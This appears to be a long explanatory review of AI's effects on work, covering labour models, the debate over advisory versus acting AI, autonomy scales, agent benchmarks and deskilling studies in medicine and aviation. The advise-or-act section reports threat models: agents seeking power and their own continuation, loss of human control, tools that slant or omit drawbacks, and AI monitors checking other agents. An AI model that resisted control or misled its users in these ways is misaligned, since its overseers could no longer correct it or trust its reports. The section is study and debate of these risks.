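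Whether all this counts against AI guidance depends partly on whose interests matter most. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker only if it makes human skill more valuable, so ride-hailing does not qualify, although they acknowledge that it benefits new drivers and passengers. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that the term is unclear. He would rather ask whether a technology does more good than harm and makes incomes and wealth more equal. By his standard, a fall in surgeons' pay might be welcome if it let nurses earn more and patients pay less, but a fall in aircraft mechanics' pay would be harder to defend if most of the savings went to airlines' shareholders.

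### What the model takes for granted

The model treats each occupation's bundle of tasks as fixed, but Babbage and Taylor recommended breaking such bundles up. An employer who can do this need not wait for software to master the hardest task, because he can give it to one specialist and hire cheaper people, guided by AI, for the rest. The specialist might do well, but most of her former colleagues would lose their wage premium earlier than the model implies. This would closely resemble the polarisation Braverman described.

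Autor and Thompson also assume that demand is elastic, meaning that when an occupation's work becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. Without this assumption, pay and employment could fall together. Cheaper washing-machine repairs, for example, might persuade some owners to mend machines they would have scrapped, but they won't make machines break more often. If the extra business is small, guidance could let many people into the trade while reducing the number of workers needed.

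Nobody in the model is out of work, even when demand is weak, because every worker takes the best-paid occupation open to her. The model can therefore show a former expert accepting lower pay, but not one who spends a year looking for a job.

Finally, for simplicity, Autor and Thompson's model ranks all expertise on a single scale, so that anyone who can do a hard task can do every easier one. In practice, a cardiologist may not be able to fix a washing machine. If the remaining tasks need a different kind of skill, fewer people can enter than the model suggests, and those who have that skill may keep a wage premium. But the model also leaves out what displaced experts would lose by moving to an equally skilled job in another field, where they would have to start again as beginners.

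### Whether AI will follow the pattern of computers

The model isn't specific to computers, and Autor and Thompson expect it to apply to AI as well. But AI may take over a different mix of tasks. Older software mostly took over routine work, much of which was relatively simple for the occupation. If AI takes over more of the judgement, as Autor thinks it could, and leaves more of the legwork, what happened to inventory clerks will happen to more occupations than in the past. Predictions based on the averages from 1980 to 2018 would then be too favourable to experts, even if the mechanism behind those averages still holds.

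The opportunities for newcomers may also be brief. In chess and Go, teams of people and computers beat either alone for a while, until the people no longer improved the computers' play. Acemoglu and colleagues note that driverless taxis are now spreading across American cities and could end the driving jobs that ride-hailing opened up.

They nevertheless expect AI to work better in many cases as an expert's collaborator than as a replacement. They argue that automation has to be almost flawless, whereas an expert can benefit from an imperfect tool. This gives experts some protection, but the kid with the screwdriver, like the laundromat attendant, can't spot a bad instruction, so his guide has to be nearly as reliable as full automation. The aircraft mechanic would then earn a premium only as long as the guide made mistakes that only a mechanic would notice.

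## The dispute over whether AI should advise or act

If an AI guide has to be almost flawless before an untrained person can rely on it, the person may seem unnecessary. An AI that can tell the laundromat attendant which pump to buy could probably buy it too. People were arguing about whether to let AI act as well as advise years before it could do either, and those against letting it act often feared far worse outcomes than an unwanted purchase.

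### The case for advice only

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take, change or ignore that route.

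Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one of instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely results and the alternatives that scored well, whereas the agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents*, an early commentary, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. Anyone who read the first plan would reject it, but an agent that scored it highest would carry it out without that review.

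His proposal assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, which he thought was true of nearly all modern software. It also assumes that a tool has no goal it could advance by misleading its user, and that a person can judge a plan from the summary. He expected advice alone to be "extraordinarily useful", so people would lose little by not having the software act.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors develop a similar idea into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They start from the premise that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal that rules out unwanted behaviour. People may describe the goal badly, or the AI may learn a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. They add that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running and to gain power,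 because both help it succeed. If the agent were more capable than people, they could permanently lose control of it. Nobody knows how likely this is, but they argue for assessing the risk carefully before taking it because the harm could be extreme.

Bengio and colleagues think an AI poses this danger only if it combines intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question was true. Each theory would be weighted in proportion to how well it predicted the data, with an exponential penalty for the length of its description, so simpler theories would count for more. Where plausible theories disagreed, the AI would report uncertainty, so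 readers would know when to be careful.

They also expect that others may build agents anyway, so they want the Scientist AI to check those agents' proposed actions. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and a safety system would block the action if the estimate was too high. They say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent for this to work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all at the AI company Hugging Face, reach a related conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, without assuming superhuman AI. They examined how giving an agent more control would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They reason that the underlying models make mistakes, that mistakes build up when an agent takes many steps, and that each account a user connects increases the damage a mistake or a hijacker could do. For example,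 an agent given access to a bank account for shopping could also drain it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" would rule out only full autonomy, which it defines as the ability to write and run new code beyond limits set in advance. Its evidence for keeping some human control includes a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

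Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but this fits poorly with their own analysis, in which more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. They drew on research, product descriptions and news reports rather than counts of accidents at each level of autonomy. They explain how risk can grow as people hand over control, but not how quickly.

### The case for letting AI act

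In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen disputes Karnofsky's claim that people would lose little by settling for advice. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, preferably without having to drive. Similarly, the laundromat's owner gains something from a list of suppliers, but he gains more if he never has to think about them.

Gwern also argues that having a person approve each action slows everything down, and uses Amdahl's law to show by how much. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the total time and the AI's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*) times faster. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining time. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes to find a pump and the owner needs one minute to approve it. An AI ten times as fast makes the whole process only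 about five times as fast, and even an instant one makes it only ten times as fast.

How much the delay matters depends on the work. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for a human decision loses to one that doesn't. If waiting for a laundromat owner's approval makes a pump arrive an hour later, the delay does him little harm, although he may still resent having to answer the request.

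The delay would be worthwhile if the person caught mistakes, but Gwern doubts that people will keep catching them. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and chose among them. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult gives this argument some support, since experts judged that most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the AI's warnings were unjustified.

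The false missile alarm supports the other side. The people who exposed it could check the warning against other systems, whereas a chess player sees the same board that the computer has already analysed better. Human approval is therefore most useful when the person knows something that the AI doesn't. The owner may know nothing about pumps, but if he plans to scrap the machine next month, he has a good reason to refuse the order.

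Gwern makes the more unusual claim that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose what to examine or try next learns more efficiently than one that has to learn from a fixed set of examples. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then played against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games in its data, and rose from professional to superhuman level. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

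This proof concerns performance, not safety, because an agent that could have done nothing may still do harm. Many of Gwern's examples involve choices within a program's own calculations or training, such as which part of an image to study. AlphaGo learned by playing simulated games, and a developer could train an AI similarly but then restrict it to giving advice. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI without goals could even design good experiments by estimating what each would reveal. But they offer a plan rather than a finished system, so they can't show that such an AI would perform as well as agents.

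Gwern mainly predicts what people will choose, and some of those most worried about agents agree. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says companies are making AI more agentic because users want it. It also warns that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. If both points are right, limiting AI to advice would require rules that bind careful developers and their competitors. Bengio and colleagues themselves call for legislation and international treaties because they don't think technical measures will be enough.

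### Where advice and action overlap

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, also shows how advice can have some of the effects of action. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow navigation apps that the apps change the traffic they predict. The apps may make traffic worse, because a shortcut that saves time for one driver can slow everyone down if too many take it. Like the laundromat attendant, most drivers have no grounds for rejecting a particular instruction, so the tool in effect makes the decision.

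A tool's summary of a plan can also determine what a person decides. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool may leave out a plan's most important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. This could happen even if Karnofsky is right that a tool has no motive to deceive, because the software may fail to identify which drawback its user would care about. For example, the owner who asks for the cheapest suitable pump might not be told that it is the noisiest.

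Turning a tool into an agent may also take little work. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, that plan may be to put the tool in charge, since it is one of the person's most useful resources. Bengio and colleagues concede that a Scientist AI has a similar weakness, because someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach a goal and have other software carry out the answers. They propose having a second copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, so the safeguard would also rely on an AI adviser.

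An agent can also resemble a tool. If it must describe each purchase and wait for permission, the owner sees much the same information as an adviser would give him and has the same chance to refuse. The remaining difference is that the agent places the order once he agrees.

### Levels of autonomy

Because many systems fall between pure advice and independent action, researchers often grade autonomy on a scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this long-standing practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which classifies an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The table illustrates each level with the example of the pump.

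| Level | User's role | What the user does | Buying a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | The owner searches for pumps and asks the AI to compare two |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The owner chooses a supplier while the AI checks which models fit |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the AI leads | The AI asks whether price or durability matters more, then makes a choice that the owner can ask it to change |
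| 4 | Approver | Responds when the AI gets stuck or needs consent for an important action | The AI chooses a pump and asks the owner to confirm the payment |
| 5 | Observer | Monitors the AI and can only switch it off | The AI orders the pump, and the owner can read about it in a log |

Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an AI is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a simple program run unattended. Their autonomy scale differs in this way from the one by Morris and colleagues, which links higher autonomy to more advanced AI, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

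If autonomy is a choice, it can vary with the task. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for work where mistakes have serious consequences and expertise matters, and level 4 for work with many minor decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits. One exception is a sealed test environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Another is material so complex that a person who intervened would introduce errors, a situation Gwern expects to become common.

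They also suggest that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add increasing human help until it succeeded often enough. An agent that needed only occasional approval would be at level 4, and one that needed a person to plan the work would be at level 1.

But the level doesn't show how much thought the person gives to each decision. Feng and colleagues warn that users may lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. They also point out that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if a single approval from the user lets it earn money.

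Mitchell and colleagues' scale instead ranks systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls, and its top level is a model that creates and runs new code. A coding agent that asks permission before running each program it writes could be near the top of that scale but no higher than level 4 on Feng and colleagues'. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether this is true depends on the scale used.

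### How much work agents can finish alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to level 5. AI agents receive a client's instructions and files, then have to deliver finished work without further help from the client. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, and most came from freelancers who sold the researchers work they had already done for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

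Human evaluators compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent achieved 2.5%.

Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the earlier increase came from giving the agents a better setup. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety gave them a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI criticised each piece of work, and the first revised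 it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

These results make it possible to estimate when delegation saves time. Suppose a client would otherwise do the project herself and has no use for a failed attempt. She saves time on average if *p* × *T* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *T* is the time she would need, and *c* is the time she spends instructing the AI and checking its work. For a project that would take her 11.5 hours, a success rate of 2.5% means that instructing and checking must take less than about 17 minutes. At 41.3%, the limit is about four and three-quarter hours. Applying the overall rate to a project of this length seems reasonable, since the Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success did not fall as projects got longer.

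This calculation assumes that she can recognise a failure. In one project, which included redesigning a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone who looked only at the picture could have missed the model's flaws. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI as the judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators had passed only 6.3%. A client who can't judge the work herself would therefore have been unwise to rely on that AI to check it.

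The 41.3% figure also does not mean that agents could take over that share of freelance jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that required dealing with people, such as discussions with a client. Brand and Burnham note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession's work. The test supplies complete instructions, but a freelancer may spend much of a project finding out what the client wants.

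### Personal agents

Companies now also sell agents to people with no technical training. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes each as having its own cloud computer. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

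Dots compete with Muse, Meta's agent. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, reports that Dots connect to the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams and that people will eventually be able to reach them by text message. Gwern's argument implies that large companies would compete over such agents, but the competition doesn't show how much work users hand over.

Developers are also promoting agents for much longer jobs. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. A user who approved every step would lose most of the time saved. The user would instead have to set limits in advance and judge the finished work, and judging it may require as much expertise as doing it.

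## Whether experienced practitioners lose skill when AI helps them

People who check an AI's work rely on skill they gained by doing the same kind of work themselves. If the AI then does most of it, their skill may fade from lack of practice, and only a test of their unassisted performance would reveal the loss.

Colonoscopy has provided the most evidence so far. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which he or she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the video screen while the doctor is looking. Clinics can easily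 switch it off, and many already record their doctors' detection rates.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four clinics in Poland that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the software was on or off. The study includes only the 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before it was installed and 648 in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

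Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients on days when it was off. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%. Someone who looked only at the months after installation would conclude that AI had raised detection by about three percentage points, although both rates were below the original one. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing AI-assisted doctors with doctors whose unassisted performance had already declined. Testing this would require finding out which trials used doctors already accustomed to AI.

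The Polish study did not randomly assign patients to the months before or after the AI software arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Random assignment only determined whether the software was on or off once the clinics had it. The study is sometimes mistaken for a randomised experiment. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned to measure the change after exposure to AI.

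### What else changed that winter

The doctors became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that fatigue or shorter appointments could have lowered detection. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

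The patients also differed. Those in the second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age, sex and alarming symptoms hardly changed the estimate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably also differed in ways this adjustment did not cover. She also notes that the overall detection rate was below the United States target of 35%, so the result may not apply there.

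Chance may account for part of the fall. The 14 male endoscopists' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be random, while the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to the same 22.4%. The largest fall, about 12 points, was at the clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%. Ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the clinics that started with higher rates.

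*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether the doctors really lost skill, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly. The first point is weak, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of a fifth is proportionally about the same as the fall in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The second point is stronger, since doctors found advanced adenomas just as often as before. If the doctors did get worse, they were probably missing mainly the less dangerous growths.

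### Lost skill or a change of habit

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may instead have changed their habits in ways that hurt their performance when the AI was off. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite makes this plausible. Endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor who kept this habit on days without the software would miss polyps they could still recognise. People may also make less effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a set of experiments outside medicine, people who lost an AI's help gave up on more problems than people who had never had it.

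A doctor who performs worse without AI may have stopped searching carefully, or may no longer recognise a flat, pale growth. The reason makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it affects the remedy. The first doctor may need only a reminder, while the second needs retraining because only the second has lost the skill itself.

In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they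 recommend regular practice with it switched off. The Polish study did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel or chose treatments, so it cannot show whether they improved at anything else.

In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They add that the study left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that take more mental effort to spot, and that any loss of skill might be greater for these.

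### No lasting change in Norway or Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the study, the six experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the seven inexperienced ones had each done between 100 and 1,000. A colonoscopy counted as a success if the doctor found at least one polyp that they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

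The experienced doctors succeeded in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors improved clearly with AI, from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain seems to reflect which doctors did the most colonoscopies in the last phase. They were mostly those who had always found more polyps, and three of the others did 25 or fewer. Once the analysis allowed for such differences, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, or practically no change.

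The experienced doctors' result is only partly reassuring, because they may have used the software too little to become dependent on it. The software did not improve their detection while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it too much to use it effectively.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed by 53 endoscopists at a single hospital in Japan between 2021 and 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI detection software. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on characteristics that might affect the result, then tracked detection with a running total that rises when doctors do better than expected and falls when they do worse. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others stayed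 about the same.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI but only 0.7% in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed help to see them. They think the two groups of patients probably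 differed in some way that the matching missed. If so, other comparisons in the study are also less certain. This dispute is about what doctors miss while using AI rather than whether they lose skill.

### Whether the colonoscopy results conflict

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, excluding novices |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before it arrived, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | 2,356 over three years |
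| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate | At least one adenoma |
| Exposure to AI when working without it | Used it on other days | No longer used it | Used it in other rooms |
| Odds ratio after exposure (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | No comparable figure; no decline over time |

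The Polish and Norwegian findings are closer than "skill loss" and "no skill loss" suggest. For experienced doctors in Norway, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a true fall of between two and five points would fit both studies. Chance could just barely explain the gap between the two estimates. The Norwegian result is still evidence against an effect as large as the six points in Poland, at least once doctors have stopped using AI.

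The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not have shown a similar change if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas.

Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the harm may disappear once doctors stop relying on the software. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. The Japanese study makes this less convincing, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI and showed no decline. However, its data began when the software was already in use, so they would not show a sudden drop on installation like the one in Poland.

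Overall, the colonoscopy evidence is consistent with a small effect, a temporary one, or none. It gives little support to the idea that a few months of using AI permanently damages an experienced endoscopist's skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

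### Radiologists rereading their own scans

A study of chest scans avoided one of the main problems with the Polish comparison by having doctors read the same patients' scans each time. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, three senior radiologists interpreted 980 scans before they had any AI for chest scans. They then used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer. For the study, they stopped using it and reread the 980 scans unaided, then read them again after three months without AI.

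The radiologists originally reported nodules in 37.8% of the scans. Just after they stopped using the AI, they reported them in 26.5%, and three months later in 43.2%. A change in the patients cannot explain this, and the recovery seems too complete for doctors who had forgotten what nodules look like. The pattern fits better with a habit of relying on the software to find nodules, which wore off when the radiologists had to search for themselves.

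But nobody established which scans contained nodules, so a higher rate may mean more false alarms. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less, which a radiologist might see but consider too minor to report. The first reading was also part of normal clinical work, while the later ones were done for a study and relied on the images alone. By the third reading, the radiologists were seeing the scans again after only a few months. The study included just three radiologists, so it is better treated as support for a temporary effect than as a measurement of its size.

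Fear of losing skill is more widespread than evidence of it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about it. In software engineering, Margondai and colleagues found only records of code changes and programmers' own reports, neither of which shows what an experienced programmer can do unaided. The best-known experiment on programmers tested whether they learned something new, not whether they lost skill they already had. The accountants who could no longer carry out one of their own processes remain among the clearest cases of lost skill in office work, but they had relied on conventional software, and for years rather than months.

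### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation. The researchers removed different kinds of automation in turn to see which skills the pilots had kept.

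The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. Most could still read the basic instruments and hold a course, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They made more errors when abandoning a landing and climbing away, a busy moment, but Casner and colleagues describe the overall weakness as rustiness.

Keeping track of the flight was much harder for the pilots. Without the navigation computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made errors because they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

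The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 slowed until the controls shook, warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Half the pilots triggered this warning at least four times.

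These results match older research on forgetting. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues discuss, pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls but had become much worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. If AI has the same effect, a mechanic who lets it diagnose every fault might still replace a pump as well as ever but become worse at judging whether it needs replacing.

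Supervising the automation could in principle maintain pilots' mental skills. However, pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Perhaps they had lost the habit of following the flight, but less attentive pilots may always have been worse at these tasks. The study did not test the pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who had flown without it, so it can show which skills were weak but not how much automation had weakened them.

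Even the hand-flying result has limits. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, tested 57 Airbus pilots and found that their manual flying depended significantly on their level of practice and training. The kind of practice may also matter. Eleven of the Boeing pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but left on the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at reading the instruments. Following an AI's instructions by hand may be equally poor practice for deciding what to do.

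### A study that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. This would keep a busy winter from being mistaken for an effect of AI. But if AI does weaken skill, doctors who used it first would still be affected during their period without it. The trial would then understate the loss of skill, unless a long enough break separated the two periods.

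*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this difficulty. Researchers would measure everyone's skill, then introduce the AI to randomly chosen teams first. The teams still waiting for it would show how performance changed without it. At intervals, everyone would work unaided on cases with known answers, including some with planted errors. The researchers would also record how much people relied on the AI and how much they practised without it.

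For colonoscopy, the test could use recorded videos in which experts had already identified every polyp, so that a change in patients could not affect the result. The trial would need many endoscopists, not just many procedures, because individuals vary so much. Before AI, the experienced Norwegian endoscopists' success rates ranged from 12% to 37%. The trial would also have to run for years, since three months of using detection software is too short to show much about the effects of using it throughout a career.

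Even random assignment alone would not show whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. To find out, researchers could offer some of the doctors a reward for each polyp they found in the videos. If AI users then did as well as their colleagues, they would still have the skill but would have stopped using it fully. Researchers could also withdraw the AI at the end and measure how long the doctors took to recover. Those who recovered within weeks just by working unaided would probably have fallen into a habit, while those who needed retraining would have lost the skill.

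## Whether beginners learn when AI helps them

The question for beginners is whether practising with AI ever makes them able to do the work alone. They have no earlier skill to recover, whereas a doctor who has come to rely on software may have one.

If the laundromat attendant repairs twenty washing machines well with an AI guiding every step, we still don't know whether he could find the fault in the twenty-first by himself. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does a task during practice, from learning, a change in ability that lasts and carries over to new problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines learning as Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ is a person's unassisted performance before a period of practice and *K*₁ is the same measure afterwards. Beginners usually improve with any kind of practice, so Δ*K* can be positive even when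 they would have learned more without AI. The effect of AI is therefore the average Δ*K* of people who practised with it minus the average Δ*K* of people who practised without it.

Performance and learning can move in opposite directions, because the effort that slows learners down often makes the learning last. Psychologists call obstacles that help in this way "desirable difficulties".

However, some obstacles only leave a beginner stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students that compared kinds of AI feedback. Students whom the AI only prompted to reflect on their work were less likely to revise it than students whom it told what to change. Students who received both kinds of feedback revised most often.

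### Better practice, worse tests

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

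Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% lower on the exam they then took without AI. Bastani and colleagues think these pupils had used the AI as a "crutch". Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems and did not do detectably worse on the exam. Fan cautions that this suggests, but doesn't establish, that a better design can prevent the harm.

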